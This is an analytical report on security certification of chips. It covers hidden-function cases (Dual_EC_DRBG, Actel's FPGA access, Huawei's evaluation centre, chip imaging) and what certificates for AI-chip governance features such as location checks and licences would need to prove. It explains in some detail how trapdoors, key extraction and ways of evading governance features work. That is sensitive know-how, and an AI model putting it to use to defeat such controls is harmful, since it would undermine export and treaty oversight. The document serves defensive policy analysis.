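The queue of modules in process shrank from 279 on 24 February 2026 to 244 on 24 July, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) for each date. By 20 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still had 183.

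NIST names 173 of the 183 and gives the status of each. On 20 November, 74 were under review, 46 were waiting for the laboratory to respond to comments, and only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Four of those 13, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025, but a review can't start until the laboratory pays NIST's fee. The delay no longer seems to come mainly from waiting for NIST to begin reviews.

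NIST listed a further 226 modules as still at laboratories on 28 November. It publishes the list as a marketing service for vendors and doesn't know when the test reports will arrive. One of those modules is Yubico's YubiHSM 2, which has been on the list since 5 July 2024, two months before Roche published EUCLEAK. The list doesn't give the firmware version, so it doesn't show whether the laboratory is testing a version without the flaw.

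Shorter reviews could help patched products reach buyers sooner, but they also weaken the government's check on the laboratory's work, which is the schemes' main safeguard against the conflict of interest. The risk to tamper resistance is small if NIST limits shorter reviews to software at Level 1, where the certificate does not cover physical attack. The risk would be greater if NIST also shortened reviews of hardware at Levels 3 and 4.

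## Can an evaluation show that a chip has no hidden function?

ROCA was a flaw in key generation and EUCLEAK was a flaw in signing, both functions that Infineon had declared. A buyer who distrusts the vendor, its government or its factory may also want to know that a chip has no hidden function, such as one that reveals its keys in response to a secret command. Evaluators can test whether a declared function resists attack, but it is much harder to show that no undeclared function exists, and a FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate is weak evidence that none does.

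### Why tests can't prove absence

Evaluators who test a declared function know what to attack and what counts as a successful attack. They may miss an attack, as they did with EUCLEAK, but they can work through a list. To show that a chip has no hidden function, they would have to know how it behaves for every input in every state, which no practical number of tests can establish.

Suppose a chip outputs its memory when it receives one particular 128-bit number. A tester who sends it a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Until the tester sends that number, the chip behaves as its documents describe.

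Evaluators base their tests on the vendor's description of the product. Those who see the circuit design might notice an unexplained circuit, but they depend on the vendor to provide the true design. The chips they test may also differ from the ones the factory ships later.

A hidden function can enter through a published algorithm, the vendor's design, the process that turns source code into finished software, or the factory. Investigators have examined each stage, with very different kinds of access.

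### Dual_EC_DRBG and its two published points

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that NIST included in a 2006 standard. Vendors built it into products that passed FIPS 140 validation. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state. In each round it calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later outputs.

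The generator uses two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, which NIST printed in the standard. It multiplies *Q* by the state *s* to produce the output, and *P* by *s* to produce the next state. Whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *d*·*Q*. They could then multiply an output by *d* to get the next state, because *d*·(*s*·*Q*) = *s*·(*d*·*Q*) = *s*·*P*. Nobody else can feasibly work out *d* from *P* and *Q*, for the same reason that nobody can work out an ECDSA private key from the public key.

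The same trick works with ordinary powers, which are easier to follow. Suppose a generator with state *s* outputs 2^*s* and moves to the state 27^*s*, always taking the remainder after division by 101. Only the designer knows that 27 is the remainder of 2^7, so it looks arbitrary to everyone else. If the state is 10, the output is 14 and the next state is 6. The designer sees the 14, raises it to the seventh power and takes the remainder, which is 6, the next state. The next output is therefore 2^6, or 64, and the designer can predict every output after that.

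With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial and error, but the real numbers are far too large for that. The real generator also drops 16 bits from each output, so the designer would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out in 2007 that such a trapdoor could exist. Suspicion grew in September 2013, when newspapers reported that the US National Security Agency had tried to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has publicly shown that the agency knows *d*.

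A FIPS 140 laboratory could not have caught this trapdoor by testing products, because its job was to check that a module calculated the approved algorithm correctly, and a module with the trapdoor did so. Reading the source code would not have helped either, because *d* is not in the product. Evaluators could have asked where *P* and *Q* came from. If a designer derives such points by a public procedure that leaves no room to choose *d*, anyone can repeat the calculation and rule out this trapdoor. Some people suspected that ROCA was deliberate too, and its weakness also lay in a formula that the evaluators apparently took as given.

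### The hidden key in Actel's chips

Actel sold the ProASIC3, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), for military and industrial use, among others. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. The configuration contains the customer's design, which may be a trade secret. Actel claimed that configuration files "cannot be read back via JTAG or any other method". JTAG is the standard port for testing chips. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported finding a way to read the files back.

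They worked from outside, without Actel's design documents:

1. They generated programming files with Actel's own software and read off the commands that the chip uses in normal operation.
2. They sent the chip the available JTAG commands in different combinations and compared its power use. This revealed functions that the files didn't explain.
3. One of these functions asked for a 128-bit key. The chip's power use changed very slightly between right and wrong guesses, and they used this to extract the key in about a day. They estimated that the same job would take 2,000 years with an ordinary oscilloscope.
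4. The key unlocked more undocumented functions. After further work on the chip's control registers, they could read back the configuration.

The scan took two weeks. Skorobogatov and Woods found the same access in other Actel product lines, and no update can remove it because it is part of the silicon.

Microsemi, which by then owned Actel, denied that the chip had a backdoor. In eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company says there is "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". It says the access is an internal facility for factory testing that is disabled in every chip it ships, and that once a customer has programmed a chip, nobody can enter the facility without the customer's passcode. According to the electronics news site Evertiq, the researchers replied that the passcode protects the hidden access only if the customer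 also programs a special fuse, which they said Actel doesn't tell customers about.

Skorobogatov and Woods argue that someone put the access there deliberately. It has its own key, protected as strongly as the customer's passcode, and they found traces of it in Actel's design software. Robert Graham, a security researcher, thought a debugging feature more likely. In Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012), he explained that chip designers buy ready-made test circuits and can't cheaply remove them. He rejected press claims that a Chinese manufacturer had planted the access, claims the researchers say they never made. A few days later, in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), he added that Microsemi had ignored the real problem, which was that the researchers had read back the configuration despite the company's assurances.

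The two accounts are compatible. Skorobogatov reports in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later confirmed the access was the factory test interface. A company can deliberately build a test interface, mean no harm, and still leave a way to copy customers' designs. In their conference slides, Skorobogatov and Woods accept that an outsider can't tell a malicious alteration, a backdoor and an undocumented test feature apart. Buyers face the same risk from anyone who has the key, whatever Actel intended.

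According to Graham, the government had not certified any of Actel's chips to hold secrets, so the case doesn't count against either certification scheme. Evaluators working at AVA_VAN.5 would have had a better chance of finding the access, since they see the circuit design and have to consider how factory test features could be misused.

The researchers' method found a function that answered through a known port and left a trace in the chip's power use. The method could easily miss a function that responds only to a long and unlikely sequence of commands. Woods's company had patented the measuring technique and had a commercial interest in it, but the maker's confirmation supports the main finding.

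### What Britain's Huawei centre could assure

Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment had much better access. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, in Banbury, held source code for products that Huawei supplied to British telecoms networks. The centre belonged to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). The vendor therefore owned the laboratory, a closer tie than in either certification scheme, and the board existed to check whether the centre's work was reliable.

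The HCSEC Oversight Board grew less confident over time. In its 2016 annual report, it concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". By 2018, it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks could be managed in the long term, and it reached the same conclusion in 2019 and 2020. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* describes a later report that found "considerable progress" in some areas but no overall improvement in software engineering and security quality over three years.

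One obstacle was matching the source code to the software in use. A program called a compiler turns source code into the binary, the file that the equipment runs. Two binaries made from the same source code can differ, for example because the compiler inserted the date or the engineers used a different compiler version. Inspectors who compile the code themselves and get a different file can't easily tell whether the difference is harmless. If someone added a function after the review, the reviewed source code would not show it.

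The solution is a repeatable build, which produces an identical file from the same source code every time. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes an oversight report in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it intends every Huawei product in the country to have one. The evaluation centre should then be able to show routinely that the software in British networks matches the source code it holds. This was still a goal at that point, so reading the source code could not establish what the equipment was running. The NCSC also found that Huawei did not sufficiently control some security-critical software from other companies, which gave inspectors more code to trace.

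Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post that the board said in 2019 the defects did not result from interference by the Chinese state. But that judgement covers only the defects the inspectors had found, so it can't exclude a hidden function they had missed. Poor engineering also makes the search harder, because someone can disguise a deliberate weakness as another careless mistake.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

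Most chip designers send their layouts to another company's factory. To check that the factory made what they ordered, inspectors can open a chip, photograph its circuits and compare the pictures with the layout files. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this method in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023).

The study used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, named by feature size in nanometres (nm). To emulate tampering, one team made each chip differ from its layout file in ten small logic circuits, called cells. Four were logic cells where the file showed only filler, and six were logic cells of a different type from the one in the file. A second team, which didn't know where the differences were, ground away the back of each chip, etched off the remaining silicon and photographed the circuits with an electron microscope. Software then compared each cell with others of the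 same type.

| Generation | Cells in the chip | Alterations found | False alarms | Area | Imaging time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 alterations. It caught every added cell and missed three of the 24 replaced cells, all three in the 28 nm chip. It raised 517 false alarms in 3.4 million cells, or about 0.015 percent, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. In the 28 nm chip, a person would have to check 367 suspicious cells to find the seven real alterations among them.

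Puschner and colleagues hoped that better images and software would improve these results. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a method that compares the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections in each cell. The method found all 24 replaced cells. It cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but raised them from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm because it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

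The first team picked its alterations at random, but a real attacker would choose the ones hardest to see. Dorschel and colleagues looked for pairs of cells that do different jobs but look alike, and found some in all four generations. In the 28 nm chip, five pairs had identical patterns of vias. Most of the lookalike pairs do opposite jobs, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. In a processor design that they did not manufacture, swapping two or three such cells was enough to disable the check on which programs may reach protected data.

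Sharper images would not fully solve this, because the cells look alike. But designers could avoid using the lookalikes. Excluding the five indistinguishable pairs from a 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent. A factory could still insert an excluded cell, but that cell would no longer match anything in the design.

Imaging of this kind also can't detect a hidden function that the vendor put into the layout files, because the chip would match them. It misses changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon that leave the cells' shapes unchanged, although more expensive imaging can reveal some of these.

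### What each method can rule out

| Method | What it can rule out | Access needed | Use on a large processor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing declared functions | Errors in the cases that the laboratory tries | Samples and the vendor's documents | Practical, but covers a tiny share of possible states |
| Checking the origin of an algorithm's constants | A trapdoor in the constants, if a public procedure produced them | The designer's published derivation | Practical, since the chip's size doesn't matter |
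| Probing a test port | Undocumented commands that give a detectable response there | Chips on public sale and the maker's software tools | Harder, with more ports and commands to search |
| Reviewing source code and repeating the build | Functions that reviewers recognise, and changes made after the review | All source code, build tools and copies of the installed software | Slow, and covers only software |
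| Imaging against design files | Visible changes made in the factory, in the chips examined | Layout files and random samples to destroy | Very slow at present |

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a factory altered a share *f* of a batch, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include no altered one is (1 − *f*)^*n*. One chip is enough if the factory altered them all, but if it altered 1 percent, inspectors need 299 for a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip. At 36 hours each, imaging that many chips the size of the 28 nm one would take one microscope about 450 days. The inspectors must also choose the chips themselves, because a vendor or factory that had altered some would hand over the others.

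Size is an even bigger problem. The largest single-piece processors cover about 800 mm². At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to image one of them. At the same rate of false alarms, inspectors would have about 300,000 suspicious cells to check, which would take 5,000 hours at a minute each. The via method might cut false alarms by about two-thirds, and using several microscopes could shorten the imaging.

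But leading processors have much finer features than 28 nm chips, so they need more detailed images. Dorschel and colleagues also expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, although they have data for only one chip at 28 nm and none below it.

Inspectors could instead image only the part of a processor that stores and uses its keys. For a 1 mm² part, the microscope work would take about a day and a half per chip. Inspectors would still need evidence that no circuit elsewhere on the processor can read the keys or bypass that part.

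## What would a certificate for governance features in AI chips have to prove?

Governance features report or limit where an AI chip is, who uses it or what it computes, in a way that a regulator or treaty partner can rely on. Researchers have proposed several for accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. Unlike the owner of a YubiKey, who wants its protections to work, the owner of an AI chip may want these features to fail. A useful certificate would therefore have to prove that a feature keeps working for years while the owner, with the chip on a workbench, tries to switch it off or falsify its reports.

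### How the proposed features work

In a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 km away. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

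A chip's owner can delay its reply to the server but can't make the reply travel faster than light. The obvious way to cheat is to copy the private key out of the chip, as Roche did with the YubiKey, and load it into a computer in Singapore that answers the server while the chip works in Shanghai. The owner could also make the chip sign faster than the server expects. If the server allows 5 milliseconds for signing and the chip takes 1, the chip can be 600 km farther away than the server calculates.

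*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes operating licences that expire. A security module on the chip would stop it from running without a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If the issuer signs each licence digitally, the chip needs only the issuer's public key to check it. An attacker then has no secret to extract and would try to corrupt the check instead, for example with a voltage glitch like the one Kraken used on Trezor wallets. Setting back the clock that determines when the licence expires would also work.

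If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, with every block checking the authorisation independently. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks physically, which should cost far more. But if the blocks had identical designs, they would share any logical flaw in the check, just as millions of Infineon chips shared a flaw in key generation.

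Usage metering counts the chip's calculations. CNAS suggests that developers could use it to credibly report training runs above a threshold. An owner might try to reset the counter, or spread a run over many chips so each stays below the threshold. An accurate total requires the chips to exchange counts that the owner can't forge. In the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early proposal for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", the processors that enforce the rules authenticate the data they send each other.

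A limit on linking chips would let each chip exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of chips. Training a large model takes many chips working together, so the limit would stop someone from combining several small, permitted purchases into one large cluster. An attacker could try to give a chip the identity of an approved one or send the data through a connection that the limit doesn't cover.

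In an attested report, the chip signs a statement about the software it is running or the work it has done. CNAS's examples are the amount of computation in a training run and the dataset used. The chip produces the statement in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the owner's software can't alter, so the owner doesn't have to hand over the data. Anyone who extracted the signing key could sign false reports.

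Location checks and attested reports depend on keeping a key secret, while licences, meters and linking limits depend on a check giving the right answer. The physical requirements in FIPS 140 mostly protect keys, and erasing keys doesn't stop an owner who only wants the chip to run without a licence. Licences, meters and linking limits therefore need a chip that stops working after tampering. The *flex HEGs memo* suggests a "FIPS 140-style active mesh" that detects an intrusion into the chassis and disables the chip.

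### How much tamper resistance do the proposals ask for?

CNAS says that chip makers already sell much of the necessary technology, but don't typically design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and recommends starting with tamper-evident chips, on which tampering leaves permanent marks for inspectors to find. Later generations would be closer to tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections.

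CNAS estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. That may be realistic for tamper evidence, but it looks optimistic for full tamper-proofing, since even Infineon, which specialises in secure chips, missed the flaw behind EUCLEAK.

Later proposals are at least as demanding. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and lists this as an open challenge. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees for use in international governance, where an attacker could be a government that signed the agreement.

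The proposals give less detail about who would test the result. CNAS recommends technical standards from NIST, a government programme of simulated attacks, and a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of current AI chips. A CNAS paper from December 2024 also recommends that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. Someone would have to decide whether a particular chip had those features, and a certificate could be used as evidence.

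### The law in December 2026

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks or a substitute for them. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China, passed a House committee 42–0 in March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with minimal changes. They had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass it.

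Congressman Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version for the defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported data-centre AI chips have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting illegal diversion. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another body the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for every chip
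- location checks through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- anything else that the Secretary decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The location checks depend on the chip's tamper resistance, but the audits and company statements don't. Huizenga's text does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The first rule could therefore rely on chips whose makers didn't design them to resist this attacker. The text also names no independent laboratory or certification scheme.

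The closest thing to a certificate in the bill is a later assessment. Within two years of enactment, and then every year for three years, the Secretary would have to assess stronger mechanisms and estimate what it would cost to defeat them "at-scale". The Secretary could then require those mechanisms within two years of completing an assessment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first cost estimate could arrive as late as December 2028 and the first stronger requirement as late as December 2030. Several generations of chips could ship before then.

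The bill's supporters also hope that trustworthy mechanisms will let the US relax its export rules. The findings in the Senate version mention larger and more streamlined shipments to international partners. A flaw in a feature would do more damage if the US approved exports because of that feature than if the feature only supplemented other controls.

### NVIDIA's location software

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.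 Foster's account is plausible, but it gives no evidence about whether an owner could defeat the tracking.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out AI computing would have to use its existing tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that NVIDIA also checks customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

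The tool uses a program, called an agent, that the customer installs on the computer hosting the chips. NVIDIA says that the agent collects measurements of each chip's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate stored on the device. An NVIDIA service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. These integrity checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation. Hopper includes the H200, the most advanced chip that the US has licensed for sale to China.

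The signed measurements show that a genuine chip is running the expected firmware, but NVIDIA doesn't say they cover the chip's location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the location is estimated from the chip's operating data and network delays. A dishonest owner might be able to feed the agent false data, because owners control the host computer and the network, and NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code so that customers can audit it. That would be harder if the chip itself signed a timed reply, as in the Singapore example.

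NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence can't disable a chip. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, describes this as a deliberate choice to avoid concerns about back doors and kill switches. The tool provides location estimates and signed configuration reports but no expiring licence, and NVIDIA doesn't describe it as a way to measure customers' computation reliably enough to verify a treaty.

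NVIDIA's account of Fleet Intelligence doesn't mention a FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate. Some of the chips could still be certified, and a buyer could check NIST's list of validated modules and the Common Criteria website. But a certificate for a chip's encryption functions would not cover its location estimate. A buyer would have to confirm that the evaluated boundary includes the signing function, that the evaluation graded side-channel resistance, and that the security target treats the owner as the attacker.

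### How does the threat differ from that to a bank card?

Secure elements earned much of their reputation in bank cards, but an AI chip faces a different attacker.

| | Bank card | AI chip with a governance feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely attacker | A thief | The owner, or a smuggler supplying a new owner |
| Who raises the alarm | The cardholder | Possibly nobody until an inspection |
| Time available | Often days, until the bank cancels the card | Years |
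| Copies to practise on | Usually a few | Hundreds or thousands, including broken ones |
| Gain from each success | Access to one account | An expensive processor free of restrictions |
| Help from a government | Unlikely | Possible |
| What needs protection | One small chip | A processor, memory, power supply and firmware storage on a large board |

ENISA's table for scoring attacks already covers expert attackers with expensive equipment, but some of its limits suit smart cards better than AI chips. An attack can be rated impractical if finding it uses up 2,000 samples, but a government could sacrifice that many AI chips to find a method that unlocks the rest. The table also adds no points for time beyond four months, so a five-month search gets the same time score as a three-year one.

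The owner can also run any software on the chip and set its operating conditions. This lets the owner practice an attack on the chip itself, whereas Roche had to buy a card to practice on. Fleet Intelligence runs integrity checks daily or on demand, so an owner recording the chip as it signs might be able to trigger as many signatures as an attack required. Evaluators would have to assume that the owner could get unlimited signatures unless the chip itself enforced a limit.

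The size and heat of an accelerator make a casing like the IBM 4758's harder to build. An accelerator uses hundreds of watts and needs large surfaces to release heat. Power lines, data connections and often coolant must also pass through any enclosure, and technicians have to open servers for repairs.

Repairs and power faults will sometimes trigger a sensitive enclosure's tamper response. If these false alarms permanently disabled 0.1 percent of 100,000 chips each year, owners would lose 100 chips, worth $3 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Vendors would face pressure to make the sensors less sensitive, which would help attackers.

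### What does an attack cost per chip?

ENISA's division between finding and repeating an attack also applies to the money an attacker spends. The attacker pays *D* once to develop the method and *R* to use it on each chip, so the average cost for *n* chips is *D*/*n* + *R* per chip.

Suppose an attack costs $5 million to develop and $2,000 to repeat:

| Chips attacked | Development cost per chip | Cost of repeating | Total per chip |
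| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

The same feature could therefore deter a small smuggler but barely slow a large one. If removing the feature is worth $10,000 a chip to the owner, the attack becomes profitable above 625 chips (the $5 million development cost divided by the $8,000 net gain per chip). Doubling the development cost would only raise that threshold to 1,250 chips. Raising the cost of repeating the attack to $10,000 per chip would make it unprofitable at any scale.

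Smuggling may already be large enough to make the development cost per chip small. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers. At $30,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips, so the $5 million development cost would add about $150 per chip. A government might also pay for development itself and give the method to companies.

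ENISA adds the points for the two phases, so an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat can earn the same total as one that is easy to find but hard to repeat. For a fleet of 10,000 chips, the cost of repeating the attack matters far more. If every chip held the same signing key, then once someone had extracted it, impersonating another chip might cost $50 instead of $2,000, and the average cost per chip, including the initial work, would fall to $550.

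Inspections expose attackers to a risk that doesn't shrink as they tamper with more chips. Suppose an owner alters 100 chips in a fleet of 10,000, and inspectors examine 500 chosen at random. If tampering always leaves marks that the inspectors notice, the chance that they find no altered chips is about 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. If they notice the marks on half of the altered chips they examine, that chance is still only about 8 percent.

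But those odds depend on surprise and random selection. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a reader without legal experience, that the committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. An owner with enough warning could move the altered chips elsewhere. Tamper evidence is also useless against an attack that leaves no marks, such as recording emissions from outside an unopened case.

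### What should the certificate specify?

The evaluated boundary should include everything that could switch the feature off or give it false data. That means the security controller, its start-up code and stored firmware, the clock and counters, the circuits that measure the workload, and the connections through which the controller can stop the processor. A certificate for the controller alone would leave the same kind of gap that the British PIN terminals had. Evaluators would also have to rule out hidden circuits that bypass the controller.

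The host computer and its network should stay outside the boundary, and the security target should assume that the attacker controls them. If it assumed that the owner keeps the chip in a protected place, as the US profile for network devices does, the certificate would not cover attacks by the owner, whom the feature has to resist. The servers that time replies or issue licences need their own evaluation, because an attacker who obtained a licence-signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it.

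The security target should describe the attacker as an owner with at least five years, thousands of chips, the most expensive equipment, full control of the software and some leaked design documents. For an agreement between states, the attacker should also have government help. The certificate should give separate figures for finding the evaluators' best attack and for repeating it, with the estimated cost per chip for fleets of 100 and 10,000. Huizenga's text would already require the Commerce Secretary to provide a similar estimate.

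AVA_VAN.5, including side-channel and fault attacks, is a sensible minimum for the security controller. An EAL alone would not be enough, and a FIPS 140 certificate could support the claims about cryptography but not those about location, licences or metering. AVA_VAN.5 would still be too weak against a state that could work on the chip for years. To address that threat, the regulator would need more than one laboratory to attack the chip for longer, and a rule that breaking one chip must not reveal a secret that works on another.

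The required security level could depend on whether inspectors can reach the chips. If owners accept unannounced inspections, a certificate could focus on proving that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find. Otherwise, it would have to prove that the feature survives tampering or that the chip stops working.

The certificate should also show that the feature does not endanger the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends safeguards against leaks of confidential data and designs, and Huizenga's text directs the Secretary to examine whether new mechanisms would introduce vulnerabilities. Evaluators should list all the data the feature sends, confirm that it sends nothing else through its declared connections, and test whether an outsider could use it to shut down the chip.

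The certificate must cover the chip's whole life. In the factory, evaluators should check how each chip gets its key and whether the maker has closed test interfaces like the one in Actel's chips. After delivery, the rules should specify who may open or repair a board, how a replacement chip gets its identity, and what happens when the owner resells or scraps a chip. The *flex HEGs memo* leaves the security of the assembly chain out of its scope, so a certificate for that design would need separate evidence about the factories.

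Updates need the most careful rules because the owner may benefit from refusing them. CNAS proposes that the security module force users to install patches for known flaws. For this to work, the chip must reject unsigned updates and any return to an older, flawed version. Evaluators should test that mechanism on the original chip. The certifying body should set a deadline for evaluating each security patch and provisionally approve the patch during the evaluation, so that owners don't have to choose between a patched chip and a certified one.

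Some flaws will be in silicon or permanent start-up code, which cannot be patched. The certificate should state who must report such a flaw, how quickly the certifying body must warn every regulator that relies on the feature, and what will replace the feature. For example, the regulator could require monthly random inspections of the affected chips until their owners retire them.

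## Would foreign buyers and regulators have reason to trust such a certificate?

A certificate for a governance feature would have three main audiences. The exporting government wants a feature that the foreign buyer can't defeat. The buyer wants assurance that the chip does only what its maker declares. A treaty partner wants both, because it would depend on the feature in the other side's chips and might have to accept the same feature in its own.

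Evaluators can help the exporting government by attacking the chip and scoring the attacks. They can help the buyer much less, since no practical test can show that a chip has no hidden function. Reassuring the buyer also conflicts with the government's aim, because the vendor would have to reveal how the chip works to a buyer the government regards as a possible attacker. The government and the buyer also both care who issued the certificate.

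### Who accepts whose certificates?

Only the US and Canada run the FIPS 140 programme. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept each other's Common Criteria certificates up to a limit. The arrangement has had 36 members since Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 that issue certificates, including the US, Germany, India, Malaysia and Qatar, while the rest only accept them. China and Russia are not members, and neither are Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are buying AI chips on a large scale.

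According to Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, members of the recognition arrangement accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical group writes with the arrangement's endorsement. They treat any other certificate as EAL2, however high its grade.

Suppose France certifies an AI chip's security controller at AVA_VAN.5, meaning that every working attack on it scores at least 31 points. Under the arrangement, Japan only has to recognize the certificate as EAL2, which includes AVA_VAN.2 and requires that working attacks score at least 16. A Japanese regulator may read the French report and accept all of its findings, but France can't require it to.

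A collaborative profile wouldn't close the gap, because even EAL4 includes only AVA_VAN.3, two grades below the minimum that a governance feature needs. A suitable category may already exist, since a technical group published a profile for dedicated security components in 2020 and circulated drafts of a second version in 2024. The US used to recognise foreign certificates up to EAL4, according to an archived notice from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, but members lowered the general limit in 2014.

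European governments went further for smart cards. Under SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), members from the EU and the European Free Trade Association accept each other's certificates up to EAL4 and can agree on higher levels for particular types of product. *International Agreements*, a page from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists two such types, "smart cards and similar devices" and "hardware devices with security boxes", for which members accept French certificates up to EAL7. An AI chip's security controller might fit one of these categories, but a whole accelerator doesn't fit neatly into either.

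The members admit a new certifying body only by unanimous consent, after following its work on a certification, and they try to reassess each body at least every five years. When the higher recognition for smart cards took effect, only the German, French, British and Dutch bodies qualified, according to BSI. A member may still refuse another member's certificate if the product will protect classified information.

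Vendors from other regions can use the European system too. Biometric Update's *MK Smart, Aventra gain high-assurance certifications for digital identity markets* reports that Spain certified a smart-card operating system from the Vietnamese company MK Smart at EAL5+, with SOG-IS recognition. Vietnam belongs to neither arrangement.

The EU has since replaced its members' national schemes with one of its own, the EUCC. According to ENISA, EUCC certificates could first be issued in February 2025, and products remain subject to monitoring and vulnerability management while their certificates are valid. The Dutch scheme could issue national certificates through 27 February 2026, according to TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* describes the EUCC as the only Common Criteria scheme that EU members now mutually recognise.

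Private companies can also issue EUCC certificates, with accreditation and government authorisation. atsec has become a certifying body for grades up to AVA_VAN.4 and has approved two of its own laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, to work with it. SOG-IS had excluded purely commercial certifying bodies because it wanted "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations". A foreign buyer might welcome a certificate that no intelligence agency signed but wonder how strictly a company reviews its own laboratories.

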